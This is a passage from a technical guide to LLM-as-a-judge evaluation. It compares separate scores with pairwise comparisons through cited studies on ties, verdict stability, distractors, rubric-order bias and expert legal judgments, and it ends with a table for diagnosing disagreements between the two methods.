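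Breaking ties at random can lower the conflict rate, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the scores are better. In the lease example, suppose a coin toss picked the winner in each of the 40 pairs with equal scores. It would match the pairwise winner in about 15 of the 30 pairs that have one, and the 10 pairs in which both methods tied would become conflicts. The total number of conflicts would fall from 40 to about 35, although the coin tosses add no information about the summaries.

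*TrustJudge* also compared the scores with grades that people had checked. For Llama-3.1-70B, the new scores were closer to these grades than the old ones in 51.8% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale. This improvement is much less impressive than the fall in conflicts.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives better evidence that averaging recovers real differences. The paper tested four judge models on pairs for which people had marked the better answer. Averaging was more accurate than taking the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 cases, which covered both separate scores and comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs. In 72% of those ties, the answer people had marked as better had the higher average score, compared with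 the 50% expected from guessing. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely scores tied in 35% of pairs, and the averages were right in 69% of those.

A finer scale didn't help much when the final score was still the judge's most likely one. Moving from 9 to 99 levels raised GPT-4o's tie rate from 17% to 20% and lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B tied less often but was no more accurate. Landesberg's judge also had a fine scale, from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, so the scale was coarser in practice.

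Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before it scores can reduce the benefit of averaging. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this concentrated the probability on fewer scores, perhaps because the judge had already committed to one line of reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averaged scores were 72.7% accurate when the judge reasoned first and 79.3% when it didn't. For GPT-4o, the difference was small (87.4% with reasoning and 88.0% without). These are older models, and newer judges that reason well may gain more from the reasoning than they lose from the narrower spread.

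If a team can't see the model's probabilities, it can average several scores per output, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with *J1*. Landesberg tried this on 500 prompts with four answers each. With one score per answer, at least two answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores reduced this to 29%, but the judge picked the best answer only slightly more often, in 51.4% of cases instead of 48.4%.

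### Whether verdicts on tied pairs are arbitrary

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about pairs like the 30 in the lease example, where the scores tie but the pairwise judge picks a winner.

Landesberg had GPT-5 score and compare answers in 7,000 pairs. The results against the reference grades were:

| | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when there was a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
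| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference grades differed. When it compared these answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, and its verdicts were 78.5% accurate. Direct comparison evidently revealed many differences that the scores didn't reflect. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with a small gap in reference grades to 94.1% for those with a large one.

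In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found instead that verdicts on close pairs were often unstable. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. For each pair, Yagubyan measured the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and for each judge, eight pairs had a rate above 20%. In many of the unstable pairs, the two answers had nearly equal average scores. Yagubyan concluded that asking for a comparison can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into a verdict.

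A flip rate understates how often two single runs disagree. If 80% of verdicts favour A and 20% favour B, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. A team should use the same measure for agreement between methods and for each method's agreement with itself.

The two experiments differ in several ways that affect the result:

| | Landesberg | Yagubyan |
|---|---|---|
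| Judge | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini |
| Randomness in the main test | Temperature 0, which favours the most likely answer | Temperature 1, which allows more variation |
| Pairs | 3,662 with equal scores and different reference grades | 29 pairs of good answers, chosen to be close |
| Meaning of a small score gap | Two identical scores on a coarse scale | Nearly equal averages of 50 scores |
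| Standard | Reference grades | None |

Landesberg's 78.5% leaves out pairs with equal reference grades, where verdicts are most likely to be arbitrary. Yagubyan deliberately used only close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that both a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people depend on how far apart the outputs are. If this 2026 paper is right, the choice of pairs could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

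Accuracy of 78.5% is also compatible with frequent flips. If the most common verdict were right for every pair and the flip rate were 21.5%, 78.5% of single verdicts would be correct. The results of Landesberg's main test don't include repeated comparisons, so they can't show how stable GPT-5's verdicts were.

Yagubyan's small score gaps may partly reflect how close the scores were to the top of the scale, since the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge could have a real preference between two answers that both deserve a 9. The median flip rates were 4% and 6%, so many verdicts were stable even though the average score gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. But some of that stability may come from the order of the answers. Yagubyan says the order was random but also describes answer A as the one shown first, which makes it hard to separate a preference for an answer from a preference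 for its position.

The reference grades are a weakness in the other study. Landesberg took them from an earlier dataset, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a very similar one, with about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. The grades in that dataset came from the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg used as the judge. If it is the same dataset, the 78.5% shows how well GPT-5's comparisons match its own grades, and people might agree with those comparisons less often.

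The criteria for the two kinds of judgement also differed slightly. Landesberg's scoring prompt listed accuracy, while the comparison prompt listed relevance instead. The comparison prompt told the judge to declare a tie only if it really couldn't tell the answers apart, which helps explain why there were so few ties.

The findings therefore don't conflict. The same judge can produce some ties that hide a difference it can detect and others that reflect a preference too weak to persist in a second run.

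A team can investigate its own 30 pairs by repeating each comparison about ten times, with each summary shown first in half of the runs. If the same summary wins nearly every time, the scale is probably too coarse. If the wins are split, it makes sense to record a tie. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, while a single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time. The least stable pairs needed more repeats. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%, but a repeatable verdict can still reflect a very weak preference.

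The four pairs with opposite winners, and their scores, need the same check. Yagubyan estimates that a single score in that experiment had a margin of error of 1.2 points, so one unusual score could easily reverse the winner of a close pair. If the two methods still pick opposite winners after several scores and comparisons, random variation is an unlikely explanation. The judge may be weighing the criteria differently in each method, or a distractor such as a confident tone may be affecting one method more than the other.

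### Choosing among more than two outputs

Comparisons that work well on pairs may not be the best way to choose among four outputs. Landesberg tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and GPT-5 on 40. Each judge either scored the four answers to a prompt separately or compared all six possible pairs. The measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieved:

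| Judge | Four separate scores | Six comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Separate scoring did better for both judges and used less than half as much text. On the 7,000 pairs, by contrast, comparisons did better, with 61.2% recovery against 21.1% for scores. Those pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated overall recovery.

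The samples of 100 and 40 prompts are small, and the results varied a lot between experiments. With separate scores, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% recovery here but only 21.0% when it chose among four answers in the main benchmark. A team that wants to pick the best of four answers should therefore test both methods on sets of four.

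## Deciding which judgement to trust when they disagree

When a score and a comparison disagree, an agreement rate can't show which is right. To find out, a team needs a standard independent of both, such as a rule that a program can check, or outputs that someone has deliberately made better or worse. In studies with such a standard, scores tend to do better when the worse output has a misleadingly appealing feature, such as a confident tone, while comparisons tend to do better when the outputs are ordinary or when the better one also looks better.

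### How a confident tone affects each method

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distractors (features irrelevant to the stated criterion) sway comparisons more than scores. It used four open-weight judges, two small and two large.

The first experiment used outputs of equal quality. Each of 400 prompts asked a question and set three formatting rules, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, which a program confirmed, and then rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges had instructions to consider only the formatting rules, so the two versions should have tied:

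| Judge | Ties in comparisons | Ties by score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The comparison prompt allowed ties, and each judge saw the pair in both orders, but the judges still picked a winner more than 90% of the time. The scores were averages weighted by the judge's probabilities. Two such averages are almost never exactly equal, so the tie rates presumably refer to rounded scores.

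The second experiment used answers to MT-Bench questions. Each judge first chose between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the three distractors, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. When the judge chose again, the rewritten answer won about 35% of comparisons. When scores decided the winner, it won only 9%. All three distractors had about the same effect, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

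These percentages show how often the judges changed their verdicts. They aren't error rates, because the experiment didn't establish which answer was better to begin with. Some verdicts might also have changed after any rewrite. Adding a neutral rewrite to the experiment would show how many.

A third experiment, with the two large judges, tests whether the scores resisted the distractors only because they were too coarse to register anything. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 6, a confident tone won't change its scores, but neither will a broken rule. GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, and the judges had to prefer an answer that broke none. Both methods usually favoured the correct answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. Tripathi and colleagues then made the worse answers more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate,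 particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

So the scores reflected real differences, and the objection fails for formatting rules. But a judge can check a formatting rule without seeing a second output, so scores should do well there. The experiment doesn't cover differences of degree, such as which of two correct explanations is clearer, and coarse scores are more likely to miss those.

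Stable scores can also be wrong. In a final experiment, making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive raised those models much more in a ranking based on comparisons than in one based on scores. Yet the paper lists GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, among the three that the scores had ranked lowest. Unless that is a misprint, the score-based ranking was poor, even though it was harder to manipulate.

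### Deceptive outputs and ordinary ones

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, ran both methods on two sets of pairs that people had judged. The first has 319 pairs from a benchmark called LLMBar, in which one output follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. The second has 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench answers. Each figure is the judge's agreement with people:

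| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

With every judge, scores did better on the deceptive pairs and comparisons did better on the ordinary pairs. But the advantage of scores on deceptive pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. These judges and the ones Tripathi and colleagues tested are now old, so the problem may be smaller with current models.

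Ties may partly explain why comparisons did better than absolute scores on ordinary pairs. For the deceptive pairs, Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie. For MT-Bench, they used the scores the judge wrote down, so two equal scores counted as a tie even when people had picked a winner.

The judges often chose a deceptive output even though their explanations identified its flaw. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong comparisons and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse output. Some of the human verdicts are debatable, though. One prompt was for a witty headline summarising an article about spinach raising intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", while the judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The judge's choice at least states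 the finding, whereas the other headline turns it into a question.

Since the judges could detect the flaws, Jeong and colleagues tried a mixed method called PRePair, in which the judge analyses each output separately, then uses both analyses to compare them. On the deceptive pairs, this raised the accuracy of comparisons from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the judges wrote the same kind of analyses with access to both outputs. Accuracy was only 37.6% and 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from analysing the outputs separately.

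For GPT-4o, both versions reached 86.2%, barely above the plain comparison. On ordinary pairs, PRePair changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +0.7 points. It therefore seems most useful for a weaker judge, or when the system that writes the outputs is rewarded for making them look good, as it is when the judge's verdicts supply its training reward.

### Lawyers judging legal work

Human experts can also judge better by comparing outputs than by scoring them. In Yang and colleagues' *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged work by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had prompted the model for intermediate, good or excellent work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity, so the outputs had an intended order. On each task, a lawyer either compared the three levels in pairs or scored each with a rubric that legal experts had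 written for that task.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better output (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than it was for any one lawyer. Each correlation pools the judgements of many lawyers, about 17 for each pair of levels on a task, and pooling magnifies a small difference in accuracy. If 17 independent judgements are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. In the real data, pooled comparisons ordered two levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

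Length is a serious complication. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. Claude had rewritten the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter, leaving the excellent one unchanged. The excellent output's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

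Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't. Reversing the lengths should reverse only $L$:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives an $L$ of 13.3 points and a $Q$ of 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. If the outputs were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the samples differ and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The follow-up collected only comparisons, so it doesn't show how the longer, weaker outputs would have scored on the rubrics.

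The lawyers may have been right to favour length. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and Claude may have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker outputs. The estimate of the share not associated with length is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57%.

The study changed the criteria as well as the method. Lawyers who compared outputs gave an overall preference, while those who scored them had to follow the rubric. The result could therefore mean that comparing is the better method, or only that these rubrics left out the qualities that made some outputs excellent.

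The marks give some support to the second explanation. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the marks tied. Even between excellent and intermediate work, the better output earned more points on 14.1% of the marks and fewer on 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items did concern one of the six qualities, but mostly completeness, so the rubrics may have covered the other qualities too thinly.

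The way a rubric combines its marks can also spoil the total. When GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics, it gave better outputs more points, but it also deducted more for faults such as irrelevant material:

| Intended level | Points earned | Deductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent outputs had the lowest average total, perhaps because longer outputs give a judge more places to find fault. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent work outscored intermediate work rose from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers, it rose only from 57% to 63%, so deductions don't explain why their rubric scores did so poorly.

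Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight model judges, and all of them matched the intended order more often when comparing outputs than when scoring them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 matched it in 59.9% of comparisons and 42.7% of pairs decided by rubric scores. The figures were 70.2% and 44.9% for GPT-5.4-mini, 89.0% and 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 85.2% and 44.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 82.0% and 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three judges were Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2.

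These judges are much newer than those in the studies of distractors, so the advantage of comparisons isn't limited to old models. But a judge that preferred longer outputs would have scored 99% on this test, and GPT-5.4-mini may have benefited from this. It matched the intended order more often than GPT-5.4 did, and length and other surface features predicted its choices better (0.75 compared with 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

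The lawyers' results and the distractor results may have the same cause. Seeing two outputs together seems to make a judge respond more strongly to whatever differs between them. Comparisons therefore look accurate when the most visible difference goes with quality, as length did in the original legal outputs, but the judge looks easily misled when that difference goes against quality. Before choosing a method, a team should check whether the most visible differences between its own outputs go with quality or against it.

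### Grading two outputs side by side

A judge can also see two outputs together and grade each one. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) compared this with grading each output alone, using chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Both set-ups used the same rubric, which describes five grades for qualities such as fluency and tone, so *MENLO* isolates the effect of the second output better than the lawyers' study does.

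The eight judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Scout, o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They graded 1,766 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher grade won each pair. The table gives averages over all eight. Grade accuracy is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives all five grades equal weight, however rare.

| What the judge saw | Grade accuracy | Right winner or tie |
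|---|---|---|
| One answer, no rubric | 22.3 | 39.1% |
| One answer and the rubric | 26.5 | 41.5% |
| One answer, the rubric and three graded examples | 30.6 | 41.7% |
| Both answers, no rubric | 35.2 | 55.8% |
| Both answers and the rubric | 35.9 | 56.8% |

Seeing the second answer helped the judge more than the rubric or the graded examples did, even though nobody told the judge how good that answer was. It improved both the grades and the choice of winner. The rubric added 4.3 points of grade accuracy when the judge saw one answer, but less than one point when it saw both. Perhaps a second answer partly replaces the rubric by showing the judge what else was possible. This fits the earlier finding that people judge an unfamiliar quality better when they have something to compare it with.

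Comparing judges with the human grades may favour judges that see both answers, because the annotators also saw both when they graded. If the second answer shifted the annotators' grades, a judge that saw it too would match those grades better. To test this, people could grade single answers, and we could check whether the judges still did better with pairs.

A grade given in a side-by-side comparison isn't a pointwise score, because the same output might get a 4 beside a weak output and a 3 beside a strong one. A team that wants to apply a pass mark to side-by-side grades could show every output beside the same reference output. If the comparison outputs vary, the team should grade each output beside several of them and check how much the grade changes.

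### Errors that come from the scoring prompt

Scores avoid the order effect that comparisons suffer from, but the layout of the rubric can affect them in a similar way.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a score from a list of described levels is a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges: GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Each judge scored every output with the five levels in ten different orders, and each level appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the level listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the one listed first 28% of the time.

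When Xu and colleagues replaced scores from the usual order with averages over the ten orders, the highest-scoring of four outputs changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably come from breaking ties, which are common with single scores but rare with averages. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no position bias, the top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

The order of the criteria also matters when a judge marks several in one prompt. Moving a criterion within the list shifted its average mark by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. In the lease example, a summary's mark for clarity might depend on whether the judge had just marked its dates.

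Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the order and labels of the score levels given to five judges: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 or at random, or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, changed between 16% and 52% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-4o was among the steadiest, with 16% to 28% of its scores changing.

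Correlations with human grades can hide these changes. On one dataset, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.567 with the usual prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the altered ones. A team that looked only at the correlation would miss that an output near the pass mark could pass with one layout and fail with another.

Li and colleagues also found that when the prompt included a reference answer labelled 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give other answers a similar score. A reference labelled 5 had a weaker effect, and the scores given with it matched human grades best. A team that shows the judge only one reference should therefore probably choose an excellent one.

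Averaging scores over a few random orders of the levels is a simple remedy for the order effects. For the judges that benefited in Xu and colleagues' test, three orders achieved about two thirds of the improvement in correlation with human grades that ten did, and five achieved about 85%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference for certain positions by about a third, which is another reason to use anchors.

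### Consistent judges that miss real changes

A method can rank systems consistently and still rank them wrongly, so consistency is not enough to decide which judgement to trust. Comparisons do rank systems very consistently. Anand estimated how reliable a ranking from a single judge would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited questions, comparisons would reach 0.986. Scores would reach at most 0.623 with a generic rubric and 0.798 with MT-Bench's own prompt, so the wording of the scoring prompt also matters a great deal.

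Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured whether a judge detects the changes it should. The judges graded single sentences on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits, such as changes to the format or word order, left the claim the same. Others made it broader, such as changing "this basin" to "all basins", or stronger, such as deleting "may". Three people checked the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the main results use only edits that most of them judged to have the intended effect.

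| Judge | Verdict held after a harmless edit | Verdict changed after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Llama 4 Scout was one of the two most consistent judges but detected the fewest real changes. All seven judges detected broader claims more often than stronger ones, on average 38.3% of the time compared with 26.2%. The change detected least often was the deletion of a hedge such as "may", at 21.0%.

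The two columns depend on each other. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off on each judge's grades so that at least 90% of harmless edits didn't change the verdict. A more sensitive cut-off would have caught more real changes but also raised more false alarms. The judges were also smaller, cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better. Since the judges saw one sentence at a time, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught more changes by comparing two sentences.

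The 9% flip rate for scores in the distractor studies is reassuring only if those scores do change in response to real errors. Tripathi and colleagues' third experiment suggests that they do for broken formatting rules, but a team can't assume the same for an overstated claim or a wrong date in a lease.

Human verdicts also have weaknesses as an outside standard. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which answer people preferred on MT-Bench from surface features alone, such as length and punctuation. It was right for 67.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The lead that comparisons have on ordinary MT-Bench answers could therefore come partly from judges and people both favouring longer or better-formatted answers. On RewardBench, by contrast, always choosing the shorter output is right for 59.7% of pairs, because its designers kept the better outputs from being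 longer than the worse ones.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Neither method is always better, so a team needs to find out why the two disagree on its own outputs. Two small experiments are enough to find the reason in many cases.

The first test adds a distractor. Suppose the team takes 50 pairs of lease summaries and rewrites the loser of each comparison in a more confident tone, without changing its content. As a control, it also rewrites each loser in a neutral tone. If the confident version now wins in 21 pairs and the neutral version in 6, tone probably accounts for about 15 of the 21 reversals. The team then runs the same test on the scores. If the winner changes in far fewer pairs than it did under direct comparison, the scores are more trustworthy for pairs that differ in tone.

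In the second test, the team changes the end year from 2031 to 2030 in 50 correct summaries and counts how often the score falls. The team then has the judge compare each edited summary with a different correct summary of about the same quality, and counts how often the edited one loses. Some of these comparison summaries should leave out the end year, because two contradictory years would alert the judge to the error. A method that responds to neither the confident tone nor the wrong year is no use for this task, however consistent it is.

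The table lists common patterns of disagreement, including some that need other checks.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Check to run | Judgement to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are equal, and comparisons favour the more confident, longer or more flattering output | A distractor, unless the extra length adds useful content | Give the other output the same style without changing its content, and compare again | The score if the winner changes, otherwise the comparison |
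| Scores are equal, and the same output wins repeated comparisons in both orders | The scale is too coarse | Average several scores, and rule out a distractor | The comparison |
| Scores are equal, and the winner changes between runs or orders | There is little or no difference, or the judge favours a position | Repeat the comparison about ten times, with each output first in half of the runs | Neither; record a tie |
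| The methods pick opposite winners, and the outputs differ on a checkable fact | One method missed an error | Check the fact against the source, then plant similar errors in other outputs | Whichever method catches the planted errors |
| The winner by score changes when the levels or criteria change order | The layout of the scoring prompt | Average the scores over three to five random orders | The comparison, until the averaged scores settle |
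| Experts consistently prefer the output with the lower total | The rubric misses a quality, or its weights or deductions are wrong | Count the criteria on which the outputs differ, and recalculate the total without deductions | The experts' comparison, after a check for length, until the team has fixed the rubric |
| An output wins its comparison but scores below the pass mark | The winner may still not be good enough | Check each essential requirement separately | The score for deciding whether to send it, if the check confirms the failure; the comparison for choosing between the two |
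| Scores and comparisons agree with each other but not with people | The judge misses something in both methods, or people are responding to style | Plant an error, and have people judge versions with the same length and format | Neither, until the check shows who is right |
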